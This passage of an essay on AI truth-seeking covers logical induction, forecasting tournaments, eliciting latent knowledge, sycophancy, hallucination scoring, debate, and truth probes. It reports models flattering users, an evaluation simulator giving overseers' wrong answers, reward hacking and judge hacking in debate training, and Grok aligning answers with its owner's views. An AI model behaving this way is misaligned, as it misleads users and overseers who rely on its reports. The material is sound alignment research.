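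Oliver Schulte applied the idea to particle physics. His method looks for conservation laws, such as the conservation of electric charge, that allow every reaction physicists have observed and rule out as many others as possible. On the existing data, its predictions agree exactly with those of the conservation laws in the Standard Model, physicists' main theory of particles. An extended version can propose undetected particles, and it rediscovered the electron antineutrino. This is a piece of scientific inquiry written as an algorithm, though people specified the kind of law to look for and supplied the observed reactions.

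### Reasoning about unproved mathematics

Bayesian updating also can't describe someone who is unsure whether a mathematical claim is true. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If this is true, it follows logically from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. In probability theory, a claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian would have to be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything. Real mathematicians can't do this. Another of the paper's examples is the Riemann Hypothesis, which in 2016 had a good deal of evidence behind it but no accepted proof.

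Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%. A slow theorem prover keeps producing proofs while traders, which are programs that run reasonably fast, buy and sell shares. The prices are a *logical inductor* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

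Suppose the market prices "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents for every large *n*. About one digit in ten seems to be a 7, so a trader who kept selling these shares indefinitely would gain an average of about 10 cents a share. To prevent this, the price has to approach 10 cents, unless some fast program can predict the digits better.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if shares paid out only when a proof appeared, traders would be betting on provability, not truth. Shares in a Gödel sentence G, which is true but can never be proved, would never pay, and neither would shares in "not G", so both would be worthless. Logical induction instead values a trader's shares in every situation consistent with the proofs so far, according to the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not". In each situation, one share in G and one in "not G" are together worth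 $1, so their prices have to add up to about $1.

Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets their standard. In the long run, it also satisfies a version of the martingale property, so it doesn't predict that further thought will move its probabilities in a particular direction. This gives some support to He and colleagues' use of the property on a language model that is only thinking. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, its guarantees may take an enormous time to take effect, and its inventors admit that it doesn't "think about what to think about".

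### What people still have to supply

All of these methods need starting assumptions. Sterkenburg concludes that any learning method a computer can run, including neural networks, will succeed in some circumstances and fail in others. People also start with assumptions, from evolution and upbringing, and can't justify all of them either. A person can revise an assumption when her predictions keep failing, and so can a program that has a wider set of hypotheses to fall back on, though for both the wider set has limits too.

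A truth-seeker must also decide how much risk of error to accept. In *The Will to Believe* (1896), William James argued that "Believe truth!" and "Shun error!" are different commands. Someone who cared only about avoiding error could believe nothing, while someone who cared only about having true beliefs could believe everything. Suppose a true belief is worth 1 point, a false one costs *k* points, and having no opinion is worth 0. If the probability of a claim is *p*, it is worth believing when

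*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

If a false belief is as bad as a true one is good (*k* = 1), the child should believe that the pond is frozen when she thinks it 70% likely. If a false belief is four times as bad, she should believe it only when she thinks it more than 80% likely. She has to choose *k* before she can apply the formula, and the formula doesn't determine which value is right.

She can avoid this choice by reporting a probability instead of a yes-or-no belief, but she faces it again when she chooses a scoring rule. A forecaster who is certain and wrong gets a Brier penalty of 1 but an infinite logarithmic penalty, even though both rules are proper.

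Formalising the search for truth also raises the question of which truths to look for. The number of blades of grass around a pond is a fact, but hardly anyone would want to count them. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that science seeks significant truths, and that a truth's significance depends partly on people's practical needs and curiosity. He compares theories to maps. A map of the London Underground and a geological map of London can both be accurate, but neither is best for every purpose.

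A program can take people's interests as an input and work out which observations would serve them best. It can also learn what people tend to find interesting, much as it learned how they use the word "frozen". This would let it choose questions without anyone writing down a rule for significance, though it would still rely on human interests. A defender of the argument from formalisation would say this reliance is what matters. But a scientist who studies a disease because patients want a cure also takes her question from other people, and we would still say she is seeking the truth.

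### AI in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting is a good practical test because nobody can look up the answers in advance. Metaculus (2026) said in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models, and projected that the models might pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, the best human forecasters, on ForecastBench, a changing set of questions.

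Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that on 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems finished second and fifth. These systems use the same kind of language models as chatbots. The best ones combine models from several companies, and these models research different parts of a question and debate the answer. Developers can also test a system on past events by giving it only the information available beforehand, then adjust its instructions based on what it predicts.

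The results call for some caution. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares these tournaments to exhibition matches and says they don't prove AI systems are the equals of human forecasters. AI systems still misapply probability at times, and they can be overconfident or miss connections that other forecasters would make. Successful bets are even weaker evidence. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* describes how Preseen's co-founder used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, but we would hear less about people who tried something similar and lost money.

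Still, these systems gather evidence, weigh it and report a probability, and on this kind of question they now do so about as well as the best people. Putnam's theorem didn't prevent this, because a forecaster can win a tournament without being able to predict every possible sequence, and nobody had to describe good judgement mathematically. *Tetlock Among the Machines* accepts that AI lacks the tacit knowledge people get from living, but suggests that human forecasters often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long. An AI can do in half an hour what would take its author a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

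The models in He and colleagues' experiments were older than the tournament systems and could not search for evidence, which helps to explain their poor forecasts.

People wrote the tournament questions and decided how to settle them. This may be changing. A co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic told The Straits Times that advanced systems can also come up with their own questions about the future.

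It is less clear how well AI can answer questions about what would happen if people acted differently. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts thought the systems had improved since then but were probably still behind the best human forecasters.

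Questions about causes are even harder. Suppose a council asks how likely a skating accident is if it closes the pond. Councils tend to close ponds when the ice is thin, so accidents might be more common at closed ponds even if closing them prevents accidents. The council wants to know how much difference its decision would make this winter. For that it needs two forecasts, one for closing the pond and one for leaving it open. Only one can ever be checked against an outcome, because the council will either close the pond or leave it open.

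## Can a machine be trained to aim at truth rather than at approval?

Developers sometimes have to train a model on questions whose answers they can't check. They can reward an answer only by comparing it with something they have, such as a later observation, the result of a calculation or a person's judgement. When they use a person's judgement, the model can earn the reward by learning to say what is true or by learning to say what that person would judge to be true. Both approaches give the same answers as long as the person is right.

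A model trained to win approval is rewarded for repeating people's predictable errors. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. Training on such preferences encourages sycophancy, a model's tendency to adapt its answers to what the user seems to believe. A sycophantic model may withdraw a correct answer as soon as the user expresses doubt.

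### The weather reporter

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked how developers could train an AI system to report what it knows, even about things the developers can't check. They called this general problem *eliciting latent knowledge*. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) expressed it mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

One of their examples is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but not sunshine. The developers can check an answer about rainfall against the report, so rainfall is *observable* for them. Sunshine is *latent*, which means they have to infer it from the other measurements. The AI sees the same report, but it may be better at working out how sunny it was.

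Suppose the developers assume that the sun shines on dry days. All their training reports come from a hilltop where this is true. The AI later receives reports from a valley, where cold, still, dry mornings are often foggy. It has learned enough about fog from other text to work this out, but the developers haven't thought of it.

| Report | Sky | Honest answer | Answer the developers would approve |
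|---|---|---|---|
| Hilltop, dry and windy (in training) | Sunny | "Sunny" | "Sunny" |
| Hilltop, wet (in training) | Overcast | "Not sunny" | "Not sunny" |
| Valley, dry, cold and still (after training) | Foggy | "Not sunny" | "Sunny" |

An honest reporter and a simulator of the developers' judgement would get the same score in training, so the developers can't tell from the score which one they have made. In the valley, the two systems would disagree, and the developers would wrongly believe the simulator.

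The same thing could happen with software. Engineers might train a model to label code as correct or incorrect, using simple programs whose labels are all right. The model could still learn to predict what an engineer would say, and then approve a program whose fault is too subtle for an engineer to notice.

### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues use these definitions:

- An *honest* answer gives the value that the system's own model of the world makes most probable, given what the system observes.
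- An *evaluation simulator* gives the value that the evaluator considers most probable.
- A system is *robustly capable* on a set of situations if its answers earn the highest possible expected reward in all of them.
- A *training strategy* consists of a reward, a way of collecting data and a learning algorithm. The reward can depend only on what the developers observe.
- A training strategy is *indifferent* between robustly capable systems if, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

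The theorem concerns an evaluator who rewards answers that match her own best guess. Suppose she is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation. Then a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable systems may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

The proof compares the goal of saying what is true with the goal of matching the evaluator. Because the evaluator is always right in training, any behaviour that is best for one goal is best for the other. A system that always tries to match the evaluator is therefore robustly capable in training. An indifferent strategy could produce any such system, including this one. Outside training, this system will give the evaluator's wrong answer wherever she is wrong.

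Friedl and colleagues also consider an evaluator who makes mistakes during training. If a system can learn to predict the mistakes, it earns the highest reward by matching them, so every robustly capable system is dishonest. If the developers had included valley reports and marked "sunny" as correct, the honest reporter would have lost points. Sycophancy fits this pattern, because a rater's preference for agreement is easy to predict. Random mistakes do less harm, since a system can't learn to match them.

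This is consistent with what proper scoring rules can do, because they encourage honesty only while someone is scoring the answers. Developers need a system that stays honest when nobody is scoring it, and the theorem shows that a perfect record in training doesn't guarantee this.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem proves that training can produce a dishonest system, but not that it is likely to. If honest answering is easier to learn than imitating an evaluator, training might nearly always produce an honest system. Christiano and colleagues considered ways to make honesty more likely, such as penalising the extra computation that imitating a person might take, but they could describe how each one might fail.

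The theorem also covers only strategies that depend on a system's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers could base feedback partly on a model's internal activations, which would require a reliable way to read the model's beliefs from them.

Developers can also reduce the number of situations in which the evaluator is wrong by making latent facts observable. Astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet remained latent until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. A camera in the valley would similarly make the fog observable. The theorem wouldn't apply if the evaluator were right in every situation, but Friedl and colleagues doubt that developers will ever be able to observe every fact they care about.

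Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, which may make the developers' task look easier than it is. An advanced system might have no concept that matches "sunshine", and then it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

Nothing in the proof is specific to machines. A pupil whose only feedback is her teacher's marks may learn to write what the teacher believes, and may get the same marks as a classmate who wants to get things right. So the theorem doesn't show that algorithms in particular can't seek truth, but like the pond classifier's reliance on its labels, it is a reason to give machines other ways to check their answers.

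### Why models guess

Developers can reward the wrong behaviour even when they know all the answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect a model that fits the text well to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

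Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the tests developers use to compare models discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. On most of them, a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. If the model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so the model gets the best expected score by always guessing.

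Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, one responds "I don't know" and the other guesses, getting 3 right. A test that counts only correct answers scores the guesser higher, 73 to 70, even though it gave 27 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

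*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Multiplying this by 1 − *t* gives *p* − *t*, so answering beats abstaining exactly when the model's confidence is above the threshold. The penalty soon reverses the ranking of the two models:

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 73 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 70 | 46 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 70 | −8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 70 | −170 |

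(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

This is the same rule as the one for deciding when to believe something, with *t*/(1 − *t*) as the penalty for a false belief, so someone still has to choose that penalty. Kalai and colleagues don't think the exact threshold matters much as long as the instructions state it, because one model can then do best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence is above the stated one.

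*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a different scale. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer adds 0.15 points and a mistake subtracts 0.85. According to the paper, the rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it can accurately estimate its chance of being right. Training can help to some extent. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

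Kalai and colleagues prove that right-or-wrong grading favours guessing, but they don't show by experiment that changing the popular tests would make models guess less. Users may also prefer confident answers to admissions of ignorance, in which case training models on users' approval would encourage the guessing that the new tests are meant to reduce. Graders can also deduct points for a wrong answer only if they know it is wrong.

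### Letting models argue

When there is no answer key, developers can try to help the judge. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person or a weaker model decides which one wins. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one, so that the best way to win would be to argue for the truth.

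Researchers test this with questions whose answers they know but the judges may not. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 argued about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One debate was about whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. The judges chose between two statements before and after each debate.

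Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, from below the 50% expected by chance to slightly above it. When a single copy argued for one answer, which might be right or wrong, accuracy didn't improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Groups that combined their judgements by weighted voting did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related question that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

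The results were mixed when weaker AI models acted as judges. In one set of tests, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could have been due to chance. In panels of similar judges, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong, even when those who were right had started out more confident. Falsehoods may therefore be more persuasive in some conditions, whereas debate relies on the truth being more persuasive. The pattern reversed in more varied panels.

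*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, a strong model proposed solutions to programming or logic problems, and a weaker model judged whether each was correct. Adding a critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Neither was true of the other two pairs. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but it makes sense that a judge can't benefit from criticism if the critic knows no more than the judge. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

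These experiments used debate to judge answers, but developers can also use it in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. In the main experiments, they used an answer key only to measure how often the trained model was correct. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The model had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

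In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured it, the solver earned 0.75 points and the critic 0.25.

| Training method | Highest share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with a judge alone and training with an answer key. Two percentage points is a small gain, but with a critic the model also stayed close to its best result for much longer. That helps developers who have no answer key, because they wouldn't know when to stop training.

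The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking without some such restriction. Debate can make the judge right more often, but the reward still goes to whichever side the judge believes.

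### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004, scores answers without a judge. Each person answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 60% of a group say that a pond is frozen, but everyone predicted 50%. Each person who said "frozen" scores log(0.6/0.5) ≈ 0.18, and each who said "not frozen" scores log(0.4/0.5) ≈ −0.22. A separate part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

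This encourages honesty because a person's own opinion is some evidence of what other people think. Someone who believes the pond is frozen should expect this opinion to be more common than the group predicts. She therefore expects to score best by reporting it, provided the others are honest too.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses Prelec's method to make a language model less sycophantic. A user gives an opinion on a true-or-false question, and the model generates 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction. These responses take the place of Prelec's group, and their scores are the training rewards, so training doesn't need an answer key.

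Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in a large enough group, repeating the user's opinion has a lower expected reward than answering honestly. The proof treats each response as coming from a separate agent with its own evidence and its own beliefs about the rest of the group, which is a strong assumption about 64 samples from one model. They don't prove that training on the reward will reduce sycophancy.

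They tested this on SmolLM3-3B, a model with three billion adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards. They trained it on 800 questions and tested it on another 100. Adding the user's opinion changed the model's answer to 23% of the questions before training and 4% after. Training also raised the model's accuracy on questions that included the user's opinion from 80% to 93%. Training the model directly on correct answers worked about as well.

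The evidence is weaker than these figures make it look. Mytsyk and colleagues ran each experiment only once. Of the four other small models they tried the method on, only one showed a significant fall in sycophancy on the true-or-false questions, and only with one of two prompts. They had also used the correct answers to choose which version of the trained model to keep. An older method, which trains a model on made-up user opinions paired with correct answers, reduced SmolLM3-3B's rate of changed answers to 1% with about one eightieth as much computing.

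It is also unclear why the method worked. When Mytsyk and colleagues rewarded only the predictions, sycophancy fell nearly as much, although that part of the score doesn't depend on which answer a response gives. When they rewarded only surprisingly common answers, the model gave the same answer to almost everything.

Even if the method works as intended, it rewards honesty rather than truth. Mytsyk and colleagues say that a model with mistaken beliefs would keep them. A group that always reports its beliefs also gets the same score as one that always reports the opposite, so the method relies on the model being fairly honest to begin with. Friedl and colleagues' theorem doesn't directly cover this method, because it concerns rewards based on an evaluator's judgement. But the problem is similar, since honest and dishonest behaviour can earn the same reward.

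### Truth-seeking as a company's aim

In April 2023 Elon Musk said he would create a "maximum truth-seeking AI", and later that year his company xAI released the chatbot Grok. Musk argued that teaching AI to be politically correct amounts to teaching it to lie. He also thought that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to destroy humanity, because people are an interesting part of it.

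The problem in his first argument is real. If the people who rate a model's answers share a political outlook, training may teach the model to repeat it. But developers can't train a model to be "maximally truth-seeking" until they have a way to tell which answers are closer to the truth.

When xAI released a test version of Grok 4.20 in February 2026, Musk presented its direct answers as evidence of its superiority. Newsmax's *Musk* (2026) describes screenshots in which Grok was the only chatbot to answer "No" when asked whether the United States was built on "stolen land". Musk praised Grok because it "doesn't equivocate". Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* quotes an xAI spokesperson saying the model was "engineered to pursue maximum truth". It also describes a post in which chatbots had to answer yes or no when asked whether President Trump was right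 to authorise an attack on Iran. Grok said yes, ChatGPT said no, and Gemini and Claude said the question was too complicated for either answer.

Such comparisons are poor evidence of truth-seeking. Whether land was stolen depends partly on what happened and partly on what counts as stealing, and whether an attack was right depends on values as well as facts. A model that never equivocates will do well under right-or-wrong grading, but badly if wrong answers lose points. Hedging isn't proof of truth-seeking either, since a model that called the shape of the Earth a complicated question would mislead its users. OpenAI told Fox News that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show detectable political bias, but that figure depends on OpenAI's own method of detecting bias.

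Grok has had some clear failures. TRT World's *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4* reports that an earlier version posted antisemitic remarks the day before Grok 4's launch in July 2025. Musk said it had been "too eager to please". Later that month xAI acknowledged that when users asked Grok 4 what it thought, it sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said on the subject so it could align its answer with theirs. The company changed Grok's instructions to prevent this. Looking up the owner's opinion before answering is close to what an evaluation simulator does, though nobody has shown that training caused the behaviour.

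Grok's answers have also contradicted its owner, Elon Musk. In June 2025, one answer to a user stated that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this objectively false and said xAI was working on it. The answer is evidence that Grok does not only repeat Musk's opinions, but his response shows that "truth-seeking" can in practice mean agreeing with whoever decides which answers need fixing.

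### Truth-seeking as a government requirement

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truth-seeking. The models must answer truthfully when users ask for facts or analysis. They must also prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A separate principle requires ideological neutrality.

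The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 telling agencies to include both principles in their contracts for language models and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. The guidance relies largely on documents from the seller and a way for users to report bad answers, rather than on a minimum test score.

This definition is more useful than Musk's slogan because it covers uncertainty. It can also conflict with his praise for Grok, because if the reliable information about a question is contradictory, a model that complies with the order has to report the contradiction, even if Musk would call that equivocating.

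Supporters of the order can point out that it applies only to what the government buys, and that it responds to real errors, such as the historically inaccurate pictures of people that Google's Gemini produced in 2024. Critics worry that companies will adjust their models for everyone to protect government contracts, which would give officials influence over what other users read. They also object that the order calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma, which takes a side in a political dispute before anyone has tested a model.

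Officials also have to decide which sources are reliable, how much disagreement makes information contradictory, and where a factual answer becomes an ideological one. These decisions are easy for the boiling point of water but hard for many questions about history or public policy. If developers trained a model on these decisions, they would reward it for agreeing with the officials, which leads to the truth only where the officials are right.

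## Do language models represent the difference between true and false?

Rewards depend on what a model outputs, but developers can also examine its internal activations. Friedl and colleagues suggest eliciting latent knowledge by basing feedback partly on these activations. This requires a reliable way to read from them what the model represents as true, which researchers have been looking for since 2022.

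Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, think a network trained to predict text might keep track of which statements are true because this could help it predict what comes next. They think that ruling this out because the network's goal is prediction confuses a system's goal with its way of reaching it. Evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, not for having true beliefs, yet people form many true beliefs because these are useful. Only experiments can show whether any network keeps track of truth in this way.

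### How a probe works

As a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each of its activations contains 4,096 numbers. Researchers usually take the activation for the last token, because it includes information from all the earlier ones. They then train a probe, a simple classifier that takes only these numbers as input, to distinguish true sentences from false ones.

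Suppose an activation had only two numbers, *x* and *y*, and the model produced (1, 2) for "Paris is in France" and (−1, −2) for "Paris is in Japan". One way to make a probe is to subtract the average activation of the false sentences from the average of the true ones. Here the result is (2, 4), an arrow pointing from false to true, which researchers call a *truth direction*. Its length doesn't affect the classification, so we can shorten it to (1, 2). The probe then gives each new sentence the score *x* + 2*y* and classifies it as true if the score is positive.

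The trouble starts when we test the probe on sentences that contain "not":

| Sentence | Activation | Score | Probe's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) | 5 | True | True |
| Paris is in Japan | (−1, −2) | −5 | False | False |
| Paris is not in Japan | (1, −2) | −3 | False | True |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) | 3 | True | False |

In this example, *x* shows whether the whole sentence is true, while *y* shows only whether the city and the country belong together. The two always agree in sentences without "not", so the training sentences couldn't separate them. The probe relied mostly on *y* because *y* varied more. If we train on all four sentences, the true ones average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the new direction doesn't depend on *y* and classifies every sentence correctly.

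A probe can therefore label all its test sentences correctly without detecting truth, just as the pond classifier could do well by detecting grey skies.

### The first probes

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on labelled statements about six subjects, such as "Scandium has the atomic number of 21" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, to see whether it had learned something more general than facts about animals or cities. The probes did fairly well on the subjects left out of their training.

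Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30b, a larger model, and also got good results. But the original statements contained few negations, so the researchers made new test sets of negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover probes on three of the model's layers. Since about half the statements were true, random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

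| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated statements | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated statements, after more training | 53–60% | 57–63% |

The extra training included the original versions of the test statements and labelled negations about the other subject, but the probes still did little better than chance. They had apparently learned something that correlates with truth only in sentences without "not".

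Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already tried to find truth without any labels. Their method uses pairs of opposite statements, such as "The pond is frozen" and "The pond is not frozen". Whatever the state of the pond, exactly one is true, so a probe that detects truth should give them probabilities that add up to 1. If *p*⁺ is its probability for the first statement and *p*⁻ its probability for the second, training reduces the penalty

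(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first part enforces consistency. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything, which would be consistent but useless. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25.

This penalty isn't a proper scoring rule. A probe that gives two statements probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 can always reduce its penalty by giving 0.99 and 0.01 instead, however unsure the model is. At best, the method shows which statement a model favours, not how strongly.

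Burns and colleagues often got more than 80% accuracy. Their best average was 84.8%, with UnifiedQA. But GPT-J, the only model they tested with the same basic design as today's chatbots, scored 62.1%. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b, accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. On two of the three layers, the probes had mostly learned to detect the word "not". They gave sentences without it an average probability of more than 0.96 and sentences with it an average of less than 0.04. The method gives almost no penalty for this, because every pair contains one sentence with "not" and one without.

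Burns and colleagues had foreseen this problem and adjusted the activations to hide which sentences were negated. Levinstein and Herrmann made the same adjustment, but it didn't work on their data. They also used simple sentences, whereas Burns and colleagues mostly used longer texts such as film reviews, so the two results don't directly conflict.

A better adjustment might hide the negations, but other features satisfy the condition too. Suppose everyone in the village wrongly thinks the pond is frozen. A probe that detects popular opinion can give 1 to "The pond is frozen" and 0 to "The pond is not frozen", with no penalty at all. More generally, for any statement S and any property P, such as being widely believed,

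Pr(S is true and has P) + Pr(S is false or lacks P) = 1.

The two descriptions are exact opposites, so a probe can be perfectly consistent by detecting "true and widely believed" instead of "true".

Adding more laws of logic would rule out some of these rivals, but not all. If a world were just like ours except that the pond froze last night, the sentences true in that world would still obey every law of logic and probability, so consistency alone can't distinguish them from the sentences true in ours. Coherence theories of truth face much the same problem.

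*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) again used labelled statements and simple directions, like the arrow from (−1, −2) to (1, 2). It found clear truth directions for several kinds of statement, but these could differ even between statements about cities and their negations. *Truth Is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explained the failures with two directions, much like *x* and *y* in the table about Paris. One separates true from false whether or not a sentence contains "not", while the other reverses for negated sentences. A classifier that used both identified simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

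### Larger models and harder statements

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the problem was in the models rather than the probes. They trained probes on ordinary statements about six topics, including animals, chemical symbols and Spanish translations, and tested them on negated versions.

| Model | Topics on which probes worked for negations |
|---|---|
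| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

More capable models thus seem to represent truth more consistently, but Bao and colleagues set a low standard for saying that a probe worked. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is exactly backwards.

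They also checked whether the probes were creating the pattern themselves. When they replaced Llama-3.1-8B's trained weights with random ones, AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. The pattern therefore came from the model's training.

A probe trained on simple statements also helped somewhat in checking answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered 55.3% of a set of trivia questions correctly. Among the answers the probe classified as true, 64.1% were correct. These figures imply that the probe removed just over a third of the wrong answers and about 7% of the right ones.

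Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested statements that a model can't judge by recalling a single fact. Some required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Others were sums with one, two or three operations. These are some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
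|---|---|---|
| City facts, early layers | The same kind of facts with "not" | About 0 |
| One-step sums | City facts, including negated and combined ones | 0.96 |
| Statements about how many of two cities are in a country | The same with five cities | 0.57 |
| Statements about how many of five cities are in a country | More of the same | 0.82 |
| Two-step sums | Three-step sums | Below 0.65 |

The first result shows the mistake from the Paris example in a real model. The mistake disappeared in the middle layers, where the direction unaffected by "not" became stronger than the other. Poulis and colleagues think *Truth Is Universal* examined the model halfway through this change, because the two directions were about equally strong in the layer it studied.

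The model seems to represent truth well for facts it can recall and for one-step sums, but much less clearly when it has to keep track of intermediate results. Performance on counting fell once the list had three cities. With two, the model could avoid counting by checking whether both were in the country. The truth direction also depended on the wording of the prompt. For simple city facts, putting "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it produced a direction almost at right angles to the one for the statement alone, while adding only the question changed the direction very little.

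Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could answer these questions, so some failures may show only that a model couldn't answer. Their probes also used a single token and could detect only linear patterns. The largest model they tested had nine billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models people now use.

A high score can be misleading if the wording gives away the answer. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes comparing each probe's score with a floor (how well simple features of the input predict the answer) and a ceiling (how well the whole input could predict it). If a probe scores 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.9, the probe has recovered (0.6 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 25% of the available improvement when the floor is 0.5, but 67% when the floor is 0.

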